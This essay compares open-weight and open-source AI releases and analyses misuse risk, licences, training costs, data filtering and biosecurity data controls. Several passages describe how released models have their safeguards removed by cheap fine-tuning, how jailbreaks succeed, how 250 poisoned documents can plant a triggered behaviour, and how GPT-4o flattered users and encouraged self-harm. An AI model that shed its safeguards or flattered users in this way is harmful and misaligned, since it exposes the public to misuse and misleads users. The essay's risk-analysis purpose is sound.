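RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* applied the categories to 68 models the firm tracks and set aside 28 as closed. Of the 40 downloadable models, 20 were Open Weights AI, 20 were Weights Available AI, and none was open source in either of the G7 senses.

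The result depends partly on which models RedMonk tracks. The firm left out Olmo and Pythia, two open source models, because it did not consider them competitive with the others. The count therefore shows only that none of the leading commercial models were open source.

RedMonk mentions some borderline cases, including IBM, which publishes detailed accounts of its training methods but not the code. It also credits DeepSeek with releasing some code for reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards good results) and for distillation, though not the full training code. The European index's reviewers found less than that in R1's repository.

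The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) gives some support for the even split between licences. It notes that half of the ten most-used models in a Mozilla report have a licence the Initiative approves. This is weak confirmation because it covers only ten models, but it also suggests that restrictive licences are common among the models people use most.

RedMonk concludes that the G7 ministers have, in practice, replaced "open source AI" with "open weights". It welcomes the change because companies could advertise their openness without weakening the meaning of "open source". But half of the downloadable models in RedMonk's sample don't qualify for the G7's Open Weights label either. If their developers use the label anyway, buyers will have the same trouble with "open weights" that they had with "open source".

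### The conflict over "open-weight"

Many researchers call any model "open-weight" if the public can download its weights, whatever its licence. This usage took time to settle. In September 2023, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) still used "open-sourcing" to mean publishing a model's architecture and weights. In January 2025, the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) referred to "so-called 'open-weight models'". In the second edition, in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues dropped "so-called" and explained that the term fits most of the models people call "open source". OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) also describes a shift from "open source" to "open weight".

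Bengio and colleagues list both Llama 4 and R1 as examples of "open-weight" in a table of release options. Under the G7 categories, R1 is Open Weights AI, but Llama 4 is Weights Available AI because of its licence. Tse and colleagues agree with Bengio and colleagues, requiring only that the public can download a model's parameters. *What is an Open-Weight Model?*, from Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, does the same. Meeker and Jacks, the Open Source Alliance, the Open Source Initiative and the G7 ministers all require a permissive licence.

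Two weeks before its article on the G7 text, RedMonk (2026) used "open weight" in a third way, only for models with restrictions, such as Llama. It called models under standard open source licences "fully open". RedMonk described this usage, which is nearly the reverse of the G7's, as an emerging industry consensus.

Some definitions are unclear because of the word "can". In July 2026 Meta, Google, OpenAI and many other companies signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter to policymakers. It defines open weight models as those that "anyone can download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". Llama 4 meets this definition if "can" means "is able to", but not if it means "is allowed to", because its licence doesn't give everyone permission to do these things.

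The broader sense suits researchers who study the effects of a release, because they want to know who can run and change the model and the licence has no effect on how the file works, while the narrower sense suits a company's lawyers, who need to know what the licence permits. The broader sense seems the better default for "open-weight", because it matches the scientific reports and because "weights" implies nothing about a licence. It then makes sense to keep "Open Weights AI", with its capitals, for the G7 category and to mention any restrictions separately.

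### Hard cases

The table compares the broad sense of "open-weight" with the G7 categories in some less straightforward cases.

| Release | Open-weight in the broad sense? | G7 category |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive licence, no training data (R1) | Yes | Open Weights AI |
| Restricted licence, with training data and code (BLOOM) | Yes | Weights Available AI |
| Public download, no licence | Yes | None |
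| Download for approved researchers only (the first LLaMA) | No | Unclear, probably none |
| Leaked weights | Depends on the wording | None |

R1 fits the G7 ministers' definition of Open Weights AI, except that its repository seems to lack the deployment code they require. But the ministers also accept code that makes a model compatible with standard programs for running AI. R1 already works with such programs, so it would be strange to exclude it on this ground.

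BLOOM shows the problem with using one scale for both questions. The G7 ministers rank it below R1 because of its licence, although outsiders can examine BLOOM's training data but not R1's. A researcher studying how training data affects a model would rank them the other way round. Bengio and colleagues avoid the problem by giving BLOOM a separate row, for models with weights, data and code available under use restrictions. This description is more informative than "Weights Available".

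White and colleagues cite a count in which nearly 65% of the models on Hugging Face had no licence. Anyone can download and run these models, so they are open-weight in the broad sense, but they don't fit any G7 category because every category requires a licence. A company that wanted to use one commercially would have no written permission to do so.

The licence on a model's page can also be wrong. White and colleagues found that developers had fine-tuned models with restrictive licences and released the results under Apache 2.0, which the original terms don't allow. Such a model is Weights Available AI even though it looks like Open Weights AI, since the person who fine-tuned it can't remove the first developer's restrictions. Buyers therefore need to check the original model's licence too.

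An open data licence of the kind White and colleagues recommend could meet the G7's definition of an open source licence, since it lets people use, change and share the weights. But White and colleagues note that the Open Source Initiative doesn't approve data licences, so a reader who checked only its list of approved licences might wrongly put the model in the bottom category.

Meta initially released its first LLaMA, in February 2023, only to researchers and organisations it approved, according to Vaughan-Nichols (2023), in *Meta releases big new open source AI large language model*. That release wasn't open-weight, because the public couldn't download it. Sijbrandij calls such a release "collaborator". The G7 text is less clear, because it doesn't explicitly require a public download. But the restrictions it describes for Weights Available AI concern how people use a model, not who may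 have a copy, so the first LLaMA probably falls outside all four categories. Llama 4 also requires users to accept terms before downloading, but that is a much lower barrier than being an approved researcher.

Someone leaked the first LLaMA within weeks, and anyone could then download it. None of the G7 categories covers leaked weights, since the developer has neither released them nor licensed them to the public. The broad definitions differ on whether leaked weights count. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 describes weights that are "shared publicly", which suggests that the developer meant to share them. Bengio and colleagues describe weights that are "publicly available", which would include leaked weights, though they discuss stolen and leaked weights separately from intentional releases. "Leaked" is the clearest word for such a model, because readers will understand that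 copies are circulating and that the developer never gave the public permission to use them.

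## Why misuse risk depends on the weights

A leaked model works as well as a licensed one. For this reason, people who study deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks or help with biological weapons, pay more attention to who can get a model's weights than to what its developer calls it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A model's weights contain its abilities, including any dangerous ones.
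2. Someone who has the weights can run the model where the developer can't monitor or ban them.
3. They can also cheaply remove its safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop it from helping with harmful requests.
4. The developer can't recall the weights.
5. Someone who has the training data and code but not the weights still has to pay for the training.
6. So the misuse risk of a release depends mainly on how capable the model is and whether people can get its weights.

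*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) makes most of these points. The benefits of a release may be larger than the risk, so the argument doesn't show that developers should keep their weights private.

A model's weights contain its abilities, but misusing them can require other resources too. A model can't attack a network without software that lets it run commands, and nobody can make a biological weapon without materials and laboratory skill. However, an attacker doesn't need the model's developer for any of these. A model's abilities can also grow after its release, because developers keep finding better post-training techniques and other people can apply them to older weights. A developer who tests a model before releasing it may therefore underestimate what people will eventually get it to do.

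### What the developer gives up

NTIA describes three consequences of releasing weights. People can customise the model in ways its developer never intended, they can run it on their own or rented computers, and the developer can no longer see or control what they do with it. Customising a model takes much less skill, money and computing power than training one, and NTIA expects the difference to grow.

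The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, points out that developers can monitor requests, filter answers and ban users only if they control access to the model. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer who releases the weights permanently loses these options. Tse and colleagues add that the developer can't trace misuse to its source. A company that runs a closed model can also add a hidden mark to all of the model's output so that others can recognise it as AI-generated, but someone with the weights can run the model without the mark.

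People can remove the safeguards trained into an open-weight model for far less than the model cost to train. Only one person has to do this, because everyone else can download the altered copy. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Researchers are working on more durable protections, including filtering the training data, but the *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes such techniques as immature.

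The clearest evidence of harm comes from image generators. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The people who make it need many images and would expect a company to ban them from its service, so a model they can run in private suits them.

### Releases are permanent

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI released that August, which people were downloading over three million times a month. If testers had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but it couldn't have made anyone switch.

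A developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't take back weights that are already public. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers who plan to release weights should respond to warning signs in their tests sooner than developers of closed models do. Better testing can't remove the problem entirely. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The same limit applies to closed models, but their developers can correct a mistake after release.

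Surviving copies of an old model become less dangerous as the model becomes obsolete, but this happens faster for some harms than for others. Companies fix the flaws in their software, so a model that is good at attacking the programs of 2026 will probably be less useful to attackers in 2030. Knowledge of how to make a dangerous pathogen loses its value much more slowly.

### The cost of training Olmo again

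Ai2 published the data and code for Olmo 3, so people can repeat the training, but the published weights let them skip it and download the finished model.

Ettinger and colleagues report that about 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of Olmo 3 Think 32B, on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. They assume a price of $2 per chip per hour, which the table also uses throughout.

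| Task | Chips and time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model from the data and code | 1,024 H100s for 56 days | $2.75 million |
| Do one round of fine-tuning on the released weights | 64 H100s for 18 hours | $2,300 |
| Run the released weights for a day | 1 H100 | $48 |

The fine-tuning figure is for one of Ai2's runs on pairs of better and worse answers, and is about 1/1,200 of the cost of training. Fine-tuning on fewer examples would cost less. The last row is for one chip because the 64 gigabytes of weights fit in an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. Renting that chip for 157 years would cost as much as training the model. Long documents or many simultaneous users would require more chips.

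The $2.75 million covers little of the research behind the model. Someone with the data and code wouldn't need to repeat the research Ai2 has already done, so the figure is a reasonable estimate of their costs. They would still need to find 1,024 chips and people who can keep the chips working together for eight weeks.

Small models are much cheaper to train. *Puro-2B* (2026) reports training a model with about 2 billion weights for $6,891 on RTX 5090 consumer graphics cards. Many attackers could afford that, so the training data and code are almost as useful to them as the weights. But a model of that size is far less capable than the ones that worry governments.

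Leading models cost more to train than Olmo. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that training Kimi K2.5, a leading open-weight model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. A common rule of thumb is six calculations per weight per token, which gives about 1.1 × 10²⁴ for Olmo's 32 billion weights and 5.7 trillion tokens. Kimi K2.5 therefore took about five times as much computing, which would cost roughly $15 million if each calculation cost the same as Olmo's.

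A government could easily pay that, so withholding the weights of such a model wouldn't stop one that had the data and code, but it would stop most individuals and small groups. When OpenAI researchers studied the risks of gpt-oss, they similarly assumed that even a skilled attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing couldn't train a comparable model from scratch (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

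### Misuse of closed models

People also misuse closed models. NTIA acknowledges that users can get around a closed model's safeguards with carefully worded requests or by fine-tuning the model through the developer's service. Casper and colleagues note that several of the tampering studies they cite used such services. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers given ten attempts to get past a model's safeguards succeed about half the time.

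These failures weaken the case for treating closed models as safe, but the developer can still act after an attack succeeds. It can ban the user, fix the weakness for everyone or withdraw the model. How much this helps depends on the kind of misuse. If someone needs only one dangerous answer, a ban comes too late. An automated cyberattack takes much longer and gives the developer far more to notice. In AISI's simulated attacks on a company network, each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. A closed model's developer could see all of that activity, but would still have to recognise it as an attack.

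Another objection is that keeping a model's weights private doesn't keep all of its abilities private, because someone can distil the model by training another one on its answers.

Distillation, however, requires a good model to start from, computing power to train it, and so many requests that the developer may notice. The copy may also be worse than the original. The copy is itself a new set of weights, so if it is dangerous, the risk depends on who can get them. Distillation is therefore a good reason to expect open-weight models to keep catching up, but it doesn't make the licence or the original training code more important.

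Fine-tuning a decent base model on published answers from a stronger model can pass on some of the stronger model's abilities. Ai2's post-training data, for instance, includes AI-written examples with long chains of reasoning. Lacking the stronger model's weights is therefore a bigger barrier for someone who has only ordinary web text than for someone who has that model's output.

### Hardware for the largest models

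Some open-weight models are too large for most people to run. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes and would need 25 H100s just to hold it. Tse and colleagues argue that the risk from the largest models is therefore concentrated among well-resourced attackers. NTIA says that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well legal tools such as takedown requests work. A company that rents out computers is easier to find than an anonymous person with a laptop, and it has a reputation to protect.

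But 25 H100s would cost only $50 an hour at the price used above. Most hobbyists couldn't pay that for long, but a small criminal group could. Hardware requirements also delay access more than they prevent it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of the best models within a year.

Developers' prices also suggest that running a large model is cheap. AISI estimated that one of its simulated attacks, at 100 million tokens, would cost about $46 with the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The same number of tokens cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. However, these prices are for the developers' own services, where the developers can still monitor use. Someone who wanted privacy would have to rent or buy chips, and would probably pay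 more per token because the chips would sit idle most of the time.

### Weak models and the capability gap

A model that can only summarise emails is not much use to an attacker, however its developer releases it. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models were about 400 times larger than others, and argue that one policy shouldn't cover them all. This is a fair objection to treating all open-weight models as dangerous, but it doesn't apply to the argument above, whose conclusion depends on how capable the model is as well as on whether people can get the weights.

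The ability needed for misuse can be quite narrow. An image generator doesn't need to be good at mathematics or programming to produce abusive pictures. But for cyberattacks and biological weapons, the main question is how close open-weight models are to the best closed ones.

Open-weight models are about three months behind closed ones, according to the latest estimate. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score the closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4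 November.

Epoch AI's own index showed open-weight models trailing closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. In October 2025, Epoch had put the average at about three months. The two estimates are too close to show that closed models are pulling further ahead, but they don't suggest that the gap is about to disappear.

In cybersecurity the gap seems somewhat wider. AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In October 2026 Epoch AI tested GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3,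 and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap at six to seven months.

Developers' own results can make the gap look smaller. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 beat two leading American models at finding known security flaws but trailed both at exploiting real ones. Some independent tests suggest a larger gap in general ability. A comment on LessWrong's *how far behind are open models* says that the evaluator METR rated a Kimi K2 model from November 2025 about level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released that February. As Raschka notes, all of these comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released.

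AISI treats the gap as time to prepare. Defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have an equally capable model without safeguards. The gap also limits what a company achieves by keeping its weights private. If other developers release equally capable open-weight models a few months later, the company has only delayed the risk by that long.

Open-weight developers can lengthen the delay, and Z.ai did so with GLM-5.3. Axios reports that Z.ai first gave the model only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that the company held back the weights while it finished its safety work. Z.ai evidently thought that releasing the weights was the step that needed the most care.

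By October, Epoch AI had listed GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model. That month it also reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 each. This is strong evidence that open-weight models are no longer too weak to matter.

Evidence from real attacks is harder to interpret. Axios also reports that researchers at the company Dream found "open-source AI agents" in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government. An agent is software that lets a model carry out a series of actions. Open-source agent software can run a closed model, so the attackers may not have used an open-weight one.

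### Marginal risk and the gpt-oss study

Even a capable open-weight model might add little risk if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, such as from a library book. NTIA therefore asks about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond that from closed models and other existing technology. This is a sensible test, because otherwise one could blame open-weight models for harm that criminals could have done without them.

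Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI examined two questions, described in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The first was whether attackers could modify the model until it reached "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

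Wallace and colleagues made the most dangerous versions of gpt-oss they could and compared them with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. Overall, the modified gpt-oss did worse than o3, which was below the "High" level. In biology, it scored about the same as the best open-weight models or slightly better. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but wouldn't significantly advance the frontier, and OpenAI released the model.

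The company had an interest in this result, but it did more than most developers, who at the time usually tested only whether the released version refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues didn't modify the other open-weight models in the same way, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models could become, which would make gpt-oss look worse by comparison.

The comparison with o3 is less reassuring. The researchers used a version of o3 that didn't refuse harmful requests, to represent the most help an attacker could get by defeating its safeguards. If the safeguards on the public version worked even part of the time, attackers could get less help from it than from the version tested, and gpt-oss would add more risk than the comparison suggests.

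More generally, comparing each new model with the latest open-weight ones can hide how risk accumulates. If ten developers in turn each released a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each could truthfully say that its model added little risk, but together the models could add a great deal. Comparing them all with a fixed baseline would show the total. However, Zhang notes that marginal risk is hard to interpret partly because it requires a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish.

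The baseline also matters because some closed models are not available to everyone. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. Zhang reports that Anthropic decided not to release Mythos publicly because of cybersecurity concerns. If a developer had published the weights of an equally capable model that month, the existence of Mythos would not have justified calling the marginal risk small, because most attackers couldn't use Mythos.

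The gpt-oss study is evidence that one open-weight model added little biological risk in August 2025, when similar models were already available. It doesn't show that the same is true of the much more capable models released in late 2026.

Defenders can use open-weight models too, which could offset some of the added risk. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, called this overstated because hospitals can't change their tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both could be right, since most hospitals lack the many skilled engineers that Hugging Face has.

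### Whether licences offer protection

Meta's experience with Llama suggests that forbidding misuse in a model's licence doesn't stop people who intend to do harm.

Meta released the first LLaMA under a licence and also chose who received the weights. But anyone it approved could pass them on, and they leaked within weeks. People who downloaded the leaked copy had never agreed to Meta's terms. Vetting can keep weights from people who would misuse them only as long as no recipient shares them, and a leak becomes more likely as the developer approves more researchers.

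Özcan and colleagues report that Meta's open-weight models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes, although the licence explicitly prohibited this. They conclude that access to the weights matters more than legal restrictions. If the allegation is true, it supports their conclusion, because Meta had no practical way to enforce the licence against a foreign military. But the argument doesn't depend on this case, since the threat of a lawsuit adds little deterrence for someone already risking prison by planning a serious crime.

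Licences do influence people who want to stay within the law. A company will usually respect a ban on using a model in critical infrastructure, which may prevent some careless or risky uses. Licences could also matter when an attacker needs somebody else's computers to run the model. If a hosting company lets its customers use Llama in forbidden ways, Meta can threaten to end the company's licence. This gives Meta some influence over misuse of models too large to run at home, provided the host finds out about the misuse and wants to keep its licence. DeepSeek has no such power over a company that hosts R1 under the MIT licence.

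A label based on the licence is almost useless for analysing deliberate misuse. The G7 puts R1 and Llama 4 in different categories, but an attacker can download, alter and privately run either one. An analyst needs to know how capable the model is, what hardware it needs and whether people can get the weights, including through a leak.

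## What releasing training data and code adds

A model's weights are most of what someone needs to misuse it, but they are often not enough to check it. They show what the model does, but not what its developer trained it on, and often not why it behaves as it does.

### What outsiders can check with the weights

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) sets out which conclusions researchers can safely draw from experiments on closed and open-weight models. A company can change its closed model, so a result may not hold a few months later. On a test of recognising prime numbers, the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. A closed product may also contain hidden instructions, filters or a search tool, so researchers can't tell how much of a good answer comes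 from the model itself. Most closed products also return only text, without the probabilities of other possible answers.

Those probabilities can matter more than the model's answer. In one test of whether a model's text fits the physical world, a woman forgets her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with something. With the weights, a researcher can check whether the model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if neither is its first choice.

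Weights solve all these problems, because a researcher can keep a fixed copy of the model, run it without the surrounding product and see every probability it assigns. Michaelov and colleagues therefore consider weights sufficient for testing and comparing models. They also accept closed models for showing that something is possible, or for producing an answer that others can verify, such as a mathematical proof. But researchers often also need the training data, checkpoints or training code to explain how training shaped a model's behaviour.

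Many experiments need only a model's weights, so the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus overstates the case when he writes, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, that an open-weight model can't be "used for proper science". But he also lists things that people can't check without the training data, including whether it contains the answers to a test, copyrighted text or instructions relevant to bioweapons.

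### What they can check only with data or code

A model may score well on a test by repeating remembered answers if the questions were in its training data. Anyone with the weights can measure the score, but Michaelov and colleagues warn that an unknown overlap between training and test data can seriously distort the score's meaning. Researchers who have the training data can search it for each question and score the model only on questions that don't appear there. Without the data, they can write new questions and see whether the score drops, but a drop could also mean that the new questions are harder.

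Researchers can find some memorised text without the training data by giving a model the start of a passage and seeing whether it continues word for word. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) applies this method to Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA sequences. The study concentrates on sequences from plasmids (small loops of DNA found mostly in bacteria) and viruses that infect bacteria. Evo 2's developers published these parts of the training data, so the researchers can check the model's continuations against them. Without the data, researchers can infer that a long passage from a novel was almost certainly in the training data if the model reproduces it. If it doesn't, the novel may still have been there, because models don't memorise everything.

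The data also matters for security. According to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can make a model misbehave when it receives a particular prompt. Testers who have only the weights are unlikely to find that prompt by chance, but if they also have the data, they might notice the documents.

Checking a claim about a training method usually requires the training code too. Several leading developers have mentioned filtering harmful material out of their training data, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they measured success, according to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). Outsiders with the weights can test whether a model lacks knowledge of the filtered material, but not whether the filter is the reason. That requires training two models that differ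 only in the filter.

### The data-filtering experiment

O'Brien and colleagues, who mostly work at EleutherAI and AISI, ran this comparison. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. One model received unfiltered text. For the others, a program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. The strictest filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of those in the main stage of pretraining. A milder version used a small language model to keep flagged documents that were harmless in the final stage. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

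The researchers then tested the models on biology that is related to bioweapons but not dangerous in itself. When the models couldn't compare the possible answers side by side, the filtered ones did no better than chance. On other subjects, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one.

Next, the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on scientific text about it. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights) and about 300 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps, and often within a few dozen, so the researchers describe filtering as more than ten times as resistant. One of the best existing safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking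 but taught the filtered models nothing about the missing topics.

Although ten times larger, the 300 million tokens are still a fairly small amount, about 1/1,800 of the text used to train the model. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable text. Getting the text may be harder. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on an existing dataset, and report that its creators spent over $200,000 on it and the related tests.

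The filtered models could also use information supplied in the prompt, so a search tool could make up for much of what they lacked. Adding circuit breaking helped, but none of the defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The models were also much weaker than leading ones, and the test questions covered only harmless topics, so it is unclear how well the results apply to a model that could give real help with a weapon. Casper and colleagues note that filtering appeared ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. They add that model cards often leave out how much data the developer removed, which makes it hard to tell why filtering succeeds in some cases and not others.

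Later results are mixed. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went beyond filtering by repeatedly adjusting a model during pretraining to make it worse at predicting medical text. For a model with one billion weights, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens to restore its grasp of medical papers as after filtering alone. Maiwald and colleagues removed virus proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences, and could reverse the effect for under $80 even in the largest, with three billion weights. The cost rose with model size, so filtering might protect much larger models better. But they trained each model only once, and their largest was far smaller than a leading language model.

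These experiments concern which data a developer trains on, not whether the developer publishes it. A developer who filters the data and releases the weights can keep the data private without making the weights easier to misuse. Publishing the data lets other people check what the filter missed. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but held back the text they had filtered out, as a precaution.

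### Data that is dangerous in itself

Some data could help an attacker whether or not anyone releases a model. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting biological data into five levels. The lowest level covers the vast majority of the data and has no restrictions. The highest covers data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity. Researchers could run their programs on the most sensitive data in a secure computing environment and take away only results that pass a check.

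More than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the framework, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access to such data, but that people shouldn't post it where "no one can track who downloads it".

Data matters more for these models than for large language models because these models are much cheaper to train. Maiwald and colleagues trained their largest model on about 315 billion tokens. At their prices, and by the rule of thumb of six calculations per weight per token, that training would cost roughly $19,000. A small group with the right data could afford to train its own model without anyone else's weights.

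Evo 2 is an example of how much can depend on the data an attacker can get. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, fine-tuned it on public sequences from some of these viruses. In less than an hour on one H100 GPU, it became as good at predicting a closely related species it had not seen as ordinary training data. It did much worse with more distant relatives. In one virus family, 1,000 fine-tuning steps improved its predictions by only about 20%, and in another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference. An attacker would therefore need data from viruses fairly closely related to the one of interest.

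Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that open releases would be less worrying if researchers adequately controlled the data needed for harmful fine-tuning. This is the best argument against focusing only on weights, but much of the relevant data is already public, which is why the proposal concentrates on new data. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says that when the data is public and the weights are open, filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't stop them. The proposal also assumes that dangerous abilities require closely matching data, but Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already use genetic sequences, without experimental results, to predict how well viruses will thrive.

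Controls could also delay useful research. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the levels would have worked early in the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a major outbreak. This should help if officials recognise the outbreak quickly.

The case for secrecy applies to rare datasets that are hard to replace. It gives little reason to withhold the training data of a typical language model, because most of that data comes from web pages that an attacker can already read.

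### Cheaper ways to train a model

A cheaper training method could also add to misuse risk by letting more people afford to train a dangerous model. Someone who downloads weights gets one model, but a cheaper method can be used for every model trained afterwards, and its inventor can't recall it either. The added risk depends on how far the cost falls. If training a model like Kimi K2.5 costs about $15 million, halving the cost would still leave it out of reach for most criminals, but cutting it to $150,000 would not.

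But methods spread even when developers keep their training code private. DeepSeek, for instance, disclosed R1's training methods (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026, *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*). Good engineers can turn a clear description into a working program, and AI models can increasingly do it for people who lack the skill. GovAI lists helping people remove safeguards from open-weight biological models as one of the ways AI affects biological risk. Keeping the code private therefore delays others less than it used to, though Maiwald and colleagues still withheld their fine-tuning code, weights and filtered data.

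The danger thus comes from publishing a powerful method in any form, which a developer can do without releasing a model. Sharing code can also spread protections. Glarou and Jaggi published the code for their technique, so other developers can try it on their own models.

### Whether many readers find the flaws

Supporters of open source software often argue that if enough people read the code, someone will find the flaws. This assumes that people can read the code, can recognise a mistake and have some reason to look. Weights don't meet the first condition. Researchers can trace some behaviour to a model's internal calculations, but they do this by experiment rather than by reading the weights.

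Weights do allow many people to test a model. Casper and colleagues credit the release of R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the best of its time. Outsiders can also find flaws in closed models, as they did when GPT-4o began to flatter its users, but with the weights they can test more thoroughly and without the company's permission.

People can read training data, but there is too much to read in full. At 250 words a minute, without sleep, one person would need about 50,000 years to read the nine trillion tokens in Olmo's pretraining pool. Auditors have to search it with software, so they will find only the kinds of problems they think to look for. This needn't be very expensive. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, which would cost roughly $6,000 at $2 per chip per hour. That is still a lot for a volunteer, and Smith and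 colleagues point out that limited access to computing power restricts who can take part even when models and code are open.

The old argument works best for training code, which is ordinary software. A careful reader could notice, for instance, that a filter skips every file in a certain format, but would need the data to find out whether any dangerous text got through as a result.

### Whether flaws get patched

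When someone finds a flaw in an open source program, anyone can correct the faulty lines and share the new version. With weights alone, people can try to correct a model by fine-tuning it, but this is much less precise. The *International AI Safety Report* update describes how models that researchers fine-tuned to write insecure code then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. A well-meant correction could also have side effects, so whoever makes one has to test much more than the behaviour they meant to change.

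A later user may also undo the correction by accident, because even harmless fine-tuning can defeat circuit breaking. A hospital that fine-tuned a corrected model on its own documents could lose a safeguard without noticing.

With the training data and code, people can remove the cause of a flaw and retrain the model. Retraining a model like Olmo 3 costs around $2.75 million, so hardly anyone would do it for a small flaw. A developer is more likely to save the correction for the next model, and outsiders who have the data can at least say which documents to remove.

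Users must also choose to install a corrected version of a model. Updating a browser protects the user from attackers, whereas training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly protects other people from the user. A user who wants harmful answers will keep the old copy. Patching can therefore work for accidental faults, such as bad medical advice, but does little about deliberate misuse, even when the training data is public.

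### Two releases with the same weights

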